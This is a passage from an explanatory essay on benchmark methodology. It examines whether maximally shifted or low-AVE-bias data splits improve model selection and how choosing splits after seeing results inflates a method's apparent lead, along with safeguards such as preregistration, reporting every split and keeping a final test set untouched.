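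The table also shows that models trained on the harder splits did worse on new words, with the CRF scoring 0.59 instead of 0.65. A likely reason is that a maximally shifted split removes some shared word parts from the training data. In an earlier study of 11 languages, *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022) found that the share of word parts common to training and test data was one of the two main influences on how well results carried over. A team that retrains the chosen model on all its data can avoid this loss, but it will still have chosen the model by comparing weaker versions of the candidates.

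### Why a better score estimate needn't give a better order

Suppose three methods, A, B and C, have accuracies of 60, 58 and 56% on new data. On a random split they score 80, 78 and 76%, which is 20 points too high for each method but in the right order. On a harder split they score 59, 60 and 55%, all within 2 points of their accuracy on new data, but B now ranks above A.

In general, we can write method i's score on a split as

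sᵢ = nᵢ + c + eᵢ

where nᵢ is its score on new data, c is the average error of the estimates, and eᵢ is what remains for that method. The eᵢ average zero across methods, so the mean squared error is

mean (sᵢ − nᵢ)² = c² + mean eᵢ²

The common error c doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on nᵢ + eᵢ. A harder split that reduces c can therefore greatly reduce the squared error without improving the ranking.

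This fits Liu and Dorr's averages. In the table above, moving from random to maximally shifted splits cuts the shared error c by almost half, from 0.15 to 0.085. The typical size of the model-specific error eᵢ is about 0.01 for both kinds of split.

A harder split predicts the ranking of methods on new data better only if its shift helps and hurts the same methods as the shift in the new data. Making the shift larger doesn't ensure this. Søgaard and colleagues tested only one model on most tasks, so their mean squared errors can't show whether their harder splits predicted the ranking better.

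### Choosing settings for an unseen domain

Napoli and White provide the best evidence that a maximally shifted split can help choose a model's settings. They used the split for validation and held out an entire domain as new data. They trained 5,160 models on six datasets, including the tissue slides, the whale recordings and PACS.

For each unseen domain, they tried ten random combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the validation part. They trained with CORAL on three datasets and with DANN on the other three. DANN also received unlabelled examples from the unseen domain. As an upper reference, they also chose settings using labelled examples from the unseen domain ("ideal selection" in the table).

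| Validation data | Accuracy on unseen domain | Gap to ideal selection closed | Accuracy with ideal selection on the same training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 74.7% | 0% | 80.1% |
| Random split, blended examples | 75.2% | 10% | 79.9% |
| One domain held out | 75.6% | 28% | 76.9% |
| Maximally shifted, RBF kernel | 77.0% | 47% | 80.2% |
| Maximally shifted, linear kernel | 77.7% | 55% | 80.4% |

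On average across the six datasets, maximally shifted validation parts closed about half of each dataset's gap between random and ideal selection. With the linear kernel, the figure ranged from 18% for whale recordings to 90% for VLCS. Napoli and White chose datasets and training methods with a large gap so that there would be room for improvement. The benefit will be smaller where selection with a random validation part already works well.

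Changing the validation part also changes the training part, so the gain could have come from better training data. To check this, Napoli and White kept the training part from each split but chose the settings by ideal selection every time (last column of the table). Training on the maximally shifted splits gave 80.2 to 80.4%, almost the same as the 80.1% for random splits, so the improvement came from choosing better settings.

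Holding out a domain lowered the result to 76.9%, because the models had fewer domains to learn from. But this was only 1.3 points short of ideal selection on the same training data, compared with shortfalls of 2.7 and 3.2 points for the maximally shifted splits. Holding out a domain may therefore choose settings just as well, and a team could perhaps avoid the loss by retraining on all the domains afterwards. The comparison is rough, however, because on PACS, selection with a held-out domain reached 83.7%, above the 82.2% from supposedly ideal selection on the same training data.

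The advantage over holding out a domain is also uncertain. Napoli and White call the methods indistinguishable because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, though requiring no overlap is a strict criterion. For the linear kernel, the difference in the gap closed is 27 percentage points, about twice its standard error if the errors are independent, so it would be borderline in a direct test. For the RBF kernel, the difference is clearly within error.

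### Does more shift mean a better choice?

Napoli and White also tested whether accuracy on the unseen domain rises with the MMD between the training and validation parts. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the two across the five kinds of validation data in the table. It was between 0.7 and 1.0 on five datasets and −0.6 on PACS.

These correlations are high but weak evidence, because each is based on only five points. With so few, only a perfect ordering is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the tissue slides had one. Adding two more splits from the same paper, both of which also kept the proportions of each hospital fixed, lowers the tissue-slide correlation to about 0.85. One of them had a much larger MMD than the split that held out a hospital, but led to the same accuracy, 85.6%.

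Even on PACS, the exception, both versions of the maximally shifted split led to better settings than a random split did, with accuracies of 82.7% and 82.3% against 80.3%. All the MMD values on PACS were between about 0.0007 and 0.0008, so the order of the splits by MMD means little.

A validation set can also be made harder without re-splitting. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) applied 76 kinds of distortion to ordinary validation images. Choosing between methods with these images instead of the unaltered ones raised accuracy on unseen domains by 15.4% in relative terms. For choosing a learning rate, the gain was only 1.6%. This is evidence that harder validation data can help pick a method as well as its settings. But many of the candidate methods relied on outlines to make models less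 dependent on texture, and distorted images may be especially good at revealing that advantage.

### Evidence from drug discovery

Chemists have tested a related idea on models that predict whether a molecule is active, meaning that it binds to a given protein. Chemists often make many variants of a promising molecule. A random split can put these variants in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by copying the label of the most similar training molecule.

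*Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2017) uses asymmetric validation embedding (AVE) bias to measure how much a split rewards copying the label of the nearest training molecule. For each held-out molecule, the distance to the nearest training molecule with the same label is subtracted from the distance to the nearest one with the other label. If a held-out active molecule is 0.3 from the nearest active training molecule and 0.7 from the nearest inactive one, the difference is 0.4. AVE bias is approximately the average difference for held-out active molecules plus the average for held-out inactive ones. When it is near zero, copying the nearest label should not work well overall.

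Unlike the MMD, AVE bias uses the labels. Making it small removes one particular shortcut, but doesn't push the two parts as far apart as possible.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored differently from one protein or biological effect to another. Across seven public benchmarks, AVE bias accounted for 51 to 88% of that variation. Wallach and Heifets infer that many published scores may reflect memorisation. They also trained models for one protein using active molecules from another, after removing any that resembled the first protein's own active molecules. Random forests still averaged an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the inactive molecules must have carried some of the information.

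Wallach and Heifets therefore offer an algorithm that searches for splits with low AVE bias. In a Cambridge thesis, *Using Machine Learning to Predict Protein/Ligand Interactions*, Sundar (2019) tested whether scores on such splits predict performance on unfamiliar molecules. For each of 189 proteins, he set aside molecules at least 0.4 away from all the others, split the rest either at random or with the AVE algorithm, and trained three simple kinds of model.

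The typical difference between the validation AUC and the AUC on the distant molecules was 0.15 with random splits and 0.19 with AVE splits. The correlation between the two scores was 0.69 with random splits and 0.72 with AVE splits. Here the harder split estimated the AUC on the distant molecules less accurately and was barely better at predicting where the models would do well. These correlations don't measure whether the three kinds of model kept their order.

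The models trained on AVE splits were also slightly worse on the distant molecules, by 0.024 for logistic regression and 0.021 for random forests. *The Effect of Debiasing Protein–Ligand Binding Data on Generalization* concludes that the procedure deprives the model of useful information. If similar molecules do tend to bind to the same protein, similarity is partly a legitimate clue, and a split that makes it useless removes part of what the model should learn. AVE can also delete molecules, which leaves less training data.

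### When the training part no longer determines the answer

A search for hard splits can go so far that the resulting test penalises sensible learning. In *Split Optimization for Protein/Ligand Binding Models*, Davis, Mcloughlin and colleagues (2020) searched for splits of 81 drug-binding datasets with low AVE bias, while keeping about 80% of the molecules for training and the share of active molecules nearly equal in the two parts. Random forests trained on these splits did worse than guessing on 21 of the datasets.

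This happens because AVE bias adds one average for the active molecules and another for the inactive ones, and the two can cancel. If the active average is −0.3 and the inactive average is 0.3, the total is zero, which looks unbiased even though the held-out active molecules are closer to known inactive molecules than to known active ones. A model that learns from similarity will tend to get those active molecules wrong, and can do worse than a model that has learned nothing.

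Davis and colleagues replaced the sum with the square root of the sum of the two squared averages. In the example, this gives 0.42 instead of zero, so the search would avoid the split. With the new formula, only one dataset had a result worse than guessing, down from 21. The average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.26 to 0.44, where guessing would give about 0.03. Most of the datasets had only 40 active molecules, about eight of them held out, so individual results are noisy, but noise probably doesn't explain the drop from 21 failures to one.

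The same can happen with photographs. In the example where the training part contains black cats and white dogs, nothing in the data favours shape over colour. A method that classifies white cats correctly relies on an assumption built into the method or its pretraining. Such a test can be useful for comparing those assumptions, but it is a much weaker measure of how well the methods learn from data. Its ranking will carry over to new data only if the same assumption holds there.

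Training another model on some examples from the test part can show whether the labels there are learnable at all, but not whether the original training part contained enough information to learn them.

### When odd examples and wrong labels gather in the test part

A maximally shifted split can also fail because unusual examples move the averages most. For example, five of 100 photographs in one class might be almost blank because of a camera fault. A random test part of ten photographs would contain 0.5 blank images on average. If blank images have extreme features, a search that maximises the linear MMD may put all five in the test part, where they make up half of the examples. The class counts would still be correct, but the test would largely measure how each method handles blank images.

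Wrong labels can gather in the test part too, as they did in Bao and Barzilay's learned splits. A two-class example shows what this does to a ranking. If a share w of the test labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to a method's own mistakes, a method with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w = w + a(1 − 2w)

The measured gap between two methods is therefore the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2w, where w is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 40% of the labels wrong, a real lead of 10 points becomes a measured lead of 2, which chance can easily reverse. If more than half were wrong, the better method would on average score lower.

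Wallach and Heifets point out that a test every system fails is as useless for choosing between systems as one they all pass. They also warn that removing one bias from a split may introduce another. Both problems are reasons to look at the examples a search has put in the test set before using them to rank methods.

### Matching the shift to the use

A split can be harder than a random one without being as hard as possible. Practical Cheminformatics' *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* compares a random split with three ways of keeping similar molecules together, on one solubility dataset. The hardest of the three lowered R² by 0.11 relative to the random split. In a comment, a reader who applied an optimised split to the same data reported even worse results, and described such splits as a worst case rather than what one would expect in practice.

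The post recommends splitting by date where possible, since chemists train on molecules they have already measured and predict ones they will make later. But most public datasets don't record dates. Wallach and Heifets add that a split by date has its own bias, because later molecules are often variants of earlier successes and the data leave out molecules that chemists decided not to make. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) again calls for more rigorous tests of drug-binding models on new proteins, and examines whether a little data from the new protein can improve the predictions.

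## What goes wrong when the split is chosen after seeing results?

Building a shifted split involves several decisions, and some of them can affect which method ranks first. If a team makes these decisions after seeing the scores, a method may rank first by luck.

### How many splits there are to choose from

Anyone building a maximally shifted split has to choose a shift statistic, a feature extractor, sometimes a kernel and its width, the share of data to hold out, a constraint, and a random start for the search. Four statistics (linear MMD, RBF MMD, Fréchet and Wasserstein), three extractors and three holdout shares give 36 possible splits. Two versions of the constraint and five random starts bring the total to 360.

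Napoli and White's results show how much one such choice can matter. One version of their constraint fixes each class's share of the validation set, and a stricter version fixes it within every domain. On VLCS, with a linear kernel, the stricter version led to 76.9% accuracy on unseen domains, which closes 90% of the gap between random and ideal selection of settings. The looser version led to 72.4%, which closes 25% of the gap. On the tissue slides, the looser version did better, with 87.2% accuracy compared with 86.5%.

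The main results use the stricter version for VLCS and the looser one for the tissue slides, which is the better choice for each dataset. Napoli and White explain that DANN, which they trained on VLCS, was more sensitive to unequal domains. They also publish results for both versions, and each beats a random split on both datasets. But the main results alone don't show how much the VLCS figure depends on the constraint.

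Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how such choices affect a whole ranking. They reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. They kept the splits fixed and tried 288 combinations of which datasets to include, how to measure performance, how to fill in missing results and how to average over datasets. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four more came second. Ten came last or joint last in at least one.

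A researcher can get a favourable result without trying all 288 combinations. Nießl and colleagues also changed one choice at a time, keeping the option that most helped a given method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 of the 13 needed at most two changes.

### How large a lead luck can produce

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the gap between their scores varies by chance from split to split with a standard deviation of 1 point. The first method's average lead is zero on a split chosen in advance, but about 1.9 points if its inventors try 20 independent splits and report the one where it leads by the most. In about 40% of such searches, the reported lead would pass a significance test at the 5% level that ignored the other 19 splits.

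Choosing the split after seeing results can make a worse method look better. If the first method is really 1 point behind, it still has a 97% chance of leading on at least one of the 20 splits.

There is a general limit on this effect. Let the chance lead on each of m splits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest lead is at most the sum of the exponentials for all m leads, and each of those averages e^(t²s²/2). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so

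e^(t × average best lead) ≤ m × e^(t²s²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (ln m)/t + ts²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln m)/s, which gives

average best lead ≤ s√(2 ln m)

Pintelas and Livieris use the same inequality for repeated checks on a validation set. The table gives values for s = 1. Its last column uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the chance leads on any two splits.

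| Splits tried | Average best lead, independent splits | Upper limit | Average best lead, correlated splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 36 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 360 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Most of the damage comes early. Going from 1 split to 5 adds more to the false lead than going from 36 to 360.

Chance leads on different splits of one dataset are usually correlated because the splits rearrange the same examples. If the correlation is ρ, each chance lead consists of a part common to all splits and a separate part with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). Choosing a split can exploit only the separate part, so the average best lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 20 splits and ρ = 0.9, it falls from 1.9 points to 0.6. The upper limit still holds, but it is far above this average.

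Correlation also has a drawback, because re-splitting can't remove the luck that the splits share. With ρ = 0.9, even the average lead over all 20 splits has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, barely less than on a single split.

So far we have assumed that the two methods are equally good on every split. In practice, the real gap between them may depend on the shift. Suppose this gap varies between splits with a standard deviation of 1 point, and randomness in training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 independent splits then shows an average lead of 2.6 points. Retraining both methods many times on that split would reduce the lead to about 1.3 points. The remaining lead is real on that split, even though the methods are equally good on average over the possible splits. Repeated training runs therefore can't reveal that someone picked the split.

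Inflated gains from choosing after seeing results have been measured for a different kind of choice. Neural solvers for routing problems generate many candidate tours and keep the shortest. In *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, Bae (2026) estimated how much three solvers would gain from dividing a fixed number of attempts unevenly between problems. Bae first used the same noisy estimates both to choose the division and to score it, which gave gains of 2.2 to 2.6%. An exact recalculation in November 2026 put the gains at 1.1 to 1.6%. For one solver, more than half of the reported gain had come from chance errors in the estimates.

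### Picking the split where one's own method wins

The simplest abuse is to try several splits and publish the one that favours the new method. The best defence of this practice is that methods rest on different assumptions, so it's reasonable to test a method under the shift it was designed for. For example, a method that ignores image style should do well when style changes. The defence works if the researchers explain that they chose the split for this reason, limit their claim to that kind of shift, and mention the other splits they tried. Nießl and colleagues similarly accept changing a performance measure after seeing the results if the researchers justify and document the change, but not if they do it to get the result they hoped for.

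Researchers can also favour a method by choosing which datasets to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) examined what they could claim by reporting only four datasets, a common number in that field. By choosing the right four, they could make 46% of the models appear best and 77% appear in the top three. These figures don't measure how often researchers select datasets this way. The paper also counts random choices of a few unrepresentative datasets as "cherry-picking", so a selection can be misleading without bad intent.

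Readers can rarely tell whether researchers chose a split before or after seeing the results. Nießl and colleagues note that readers of a published benchmark cannot check when its authors made their choices.

### Building the split and the method together

Pintelas and Livieris designed both the splitting algorithm and the winning method, GeNeX. They describe the splitter as "a benchmarking utility" and the test set it produces as a stand-in for shifted data, not a sample from real use.

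Their choice of split is defensible. They set out to study what happens when validation scores mislead, so they needed a split on which validation scores do mislead. Their splitter doesn't use the scores of GeNeX or its rivals, and the paper also reports results on the random splits, where GeNeX doesn't win. Nothing in the paper suggests that they tried other splits and discarded them.

A team can still favour its method without seeing any scores, because it knows the method's strengths. Pintelas and Livieris give only 30% of the data to training and validation, and they explain that a smaller share increases the risk of misleading validation scores. This risk affects their method, GeNeX, less than most of its rivals. They also argue that good results under small shifts are weaker evidence of robustness, which gives the most weight to the splits where GeNeX leads.

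On the three tasks it won, GeNeX was 0.3 to 1.2 points ahead of the next-best method. If the gap between two equally good methods varied by chance across splits with a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the best of five splits would produce an average lead of 1.2 points. Leads this small need confirmation on a split that someone else designed.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also built hard splits and used them to compare their own model, CoGA2M, with LightGBM. They chose between two splitting algorithms using only the scores of the simple models inside those algorithms, so neither CoGA2M nor LightGBM influenced that step. But they then used the scores of CoGA2M and LightGBM to decide which datasets to keep. They dropped datasets on which both models failed, both had an R² above 0.9 on the held-out region, or neither had an R² above 0.5 on the ordinary split.

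These rules can change the average even though they treat the two models alike and each has a sensible purpose. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It lists 13, 3 and 6 exclusions, with two datasets counted twice, which would leave 20 of the 40 datasets, but the comparison includes 22. A table giving the reason for each exclusion would have resolved the discrepancy.

Researchers who choose a split can have their own methods in the comparison without this affecting the result. Four of the eight methods that Milbich and colleagues compared, including the top two, S2SD and DiVA, came from papers that share authors with theirs. But S2SD had already beaten ArcFace, ProxyAnchor and Multisimilarity on the standard splits, so the new splits didn't create its lead over them.

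### Picking datasets where a gain is possible

Napoli and White say that they chose datasets and training methods for which ideal selection of settings performs much better than random selection. They argue that this was necessary because, without such a gap, an experiment can't distinguish a useful selection method from a useless one.

This defence is stronger than the one for picking a winning split, because a large gap leaves room for any good validation method to help, not only the one Napoli and White proposed. The conclusion is narrower, though, because the result doesn't show how common such gaps are. Napoli and White accept this limit and add that an ordinary validation set is preferable when no shift is expected.

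The choice can still introduce bias if researchers look for the gap and measure the improvement in the same runs. Some gaps are large because the random split happened to do badly, so almost any alternative would look like an improvement, even one that is no better on average. The risk is greatest when results are noisy. The random split had a standard error of 2.9 points on both VLCS and the wildlife photographs, where the linear-kernel split gained 6.2 and 4.3 points respectively. Researchers can avoid this bias by finding the gap in one set of runs and measuring the improvement in another.

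### What a declared statistic fixes

When a split must maximise a declared statistic, the researcher can't choose where individual examples go. The upper limit on the average false lead is 11.4 standard deviations for someone who can pick any of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ balanced ways to halve a set of 100 examples, compared with 2.7 for someone who can only pick among 36 recipes. The first figure is far higher than anyone could achieve, because so many of those splits are nearly identical, but limiting the choice to recipes does reduce the researcher's freedom.

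Researchers can still choose the recipe after seeing results, and they can also choose the random start if different starts can lead to different splits. To remove the choice of start, they can run the search 20 times and keep the split with the largest shift, without using any method's score. Milbich and colleagues avoided the issue by always starting from the standard split.

One can check how far a result depends on the feature extractor by rebuilding the split with a different one. When Milbich and colleagues rebuilt their splits using other pretrained networks, the shift grew in much the same way from split to split.

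Comparing only the distances doesn't show that the methods would rank the same on the rebuilt splits. Two extractors could produce equally large shifts by moving different classes, one based on colour and the other on shape.

A fuller test would be to retrain all the methods on the rebuilt splits and compare the rankings. A quicker first step is to count how many examples the two test parts share. When each part holds half the data, two unrelated splits share about half of their test examples. An overlap near 50% would therefore mean that the second split is largely a new test, and a method that wins on both would be a much more convincing result. An overlap of 95% would mean that the choice of extractor hardly matters.

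### Fixing the recipe before training

A team can usually compute a split before it trains any of the methods it wants to compare. With almost no extra work, it can publish a dated list of the test examples and the recipe for the split before it has any scores that could influence the choice. The recipe should state the extractor and layer, the statistic and any kernel width, the holdout share, the constraint, the rule for random starts and the grounds for excluding a dataset.

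Fixing the split before seeing results stops a team from choosing it based on those results, but the team can still choose it based on what it already knows. Earlier papers may have shown which methods do well on a public dataset, and the inventors of a method know its strengths.

Preregistration makes this a formal step by having researchers file a dated plan before they see results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-phase form. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success, the baselines and how they will construct the test set. Before testing, they describe the final model, declare whether they have already used the test data, and report any changes to the first plan, which are allowed but visible to readers.

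Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to one option. One had registered a plan to fill missing values with the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data.

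This is evidence that the temptation exists and that a written plan can hold someone to a decision, but without a comparison group it isn't evidence that preregistration makes benchmark rankings more accurate. Hofman and colleagues also supplied the test set, so the students never had to commit to a split.

Bae's detailed record lists each change to the plan, its date, and whether it made a positive finding more or less likely. When one of the registered decision rules turned out to be flawed, Bae reported its result anyway and explained the flaw. But registering an analysis in advance doesn't make its estimates accurate. The paper's first version concluded that uneven division brought no detectable gain on ordinary problems, and the recalculation showed that this was wrong.

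### Reporting every split

If a paper reports every split it tried, readers don't have to trust its choice of split. In the two-method example, the average lead over 20 independent splits has a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, whereas the largest single lead averages 1.9 points. Milbich and colleagues reported all eight methods on each of their 25 splits, so readers can see from the curves whether a method leads at every level of shift or only at one. This took about 1,000 training runs, five for each method on each split.

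All 25 splits still come from one recipe, so the curves can't show what would have happened with another statistic. If only a few more recipes can be tried, it makes sense to vary the choices that affect the ranking most. Nießl and colleagues looked for these by mapping combinations of choices, with those that produce similar rankings of the methods placed close together. The performance measure and the selection of datasets changed the ranking most, and the treatment of missing results changed it least. Nobody has published such a map for the choices behind a shifted split.

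A team that wants to highlight its best split can correct for having tried several. With 36 splits, it would divide the usual 5% significance threshold by 36, so a lead would have to reach about 3.2 standard deviations instead of 2. This correction is stricter than necessary when the splits are strongly correlated.

### Splits made by outsiders

Researchers who have no method of their own in a comparison have less reason to favour one. Nießl and colleagues call a benchmark study neutral if it focuses on the comparison itself, its authors know all the methods equally well, and they design the study rationally. They add that readers can check this only partly, for example from the authors' earlier publications.

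An organiser can go further and keep the test labels secret. In the arrangement Hofman and colleagues describe, the organiser publishes training and validation data, teams submit predictions for the test examples, and only the organiser can score them. The teams then can't choose a split after seeing results, though they can still learn about the test set if they are allowed to submit many times.

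Having outsiders choose the split makes sense in principle, but neither paper measures how much it improves rankings. And if ten groups each publish a neutral split of the same data, the inventor of a method can still choose which one to report.

### Keeping a final test set untouched

The most direct way to check a result from a selected split is to test the methods on examples that played no part in the selection. A team sets these examples aside before any re-splitting, compares methods on as many splits of the remaining data as it likes, and then tests the winner and its rivals once on the examples it set aside. For the two equally good methods, the 1.9-point lead on the best of 20 splits would shrink to zero on average in this final test.

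The held-out set has to be large enough to show whether a method's lead was luck. If two methods are equally accurate but disagree on 10% of the examples, with one right and the other wrong, their measured accuracy gap on 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Halving that takes 4,000 examples. The set also has to contain the right kind of shift. A random sample from the original dataset can show that a lead was luck, but the team has to set aside all the data from one hospital to test how a method performs at a new one.

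Holding back data can also distort the estimate. Bae initially tried to remove the selection effect by choosing the division of attempts on half of the stored tours and scoring it on the other half. The estimated gains were 0.2 to 0.5%, below the recalculated 1.1 to 1.6%, because half of the tours don't give the same results as the full set. This could also happen on a benchmark with few examples per class, where setting some aside changes how well every method can learn. A team can test for this by training the methods on smaller and smaller subsets of the remaining data and checking whether their ranking changes.
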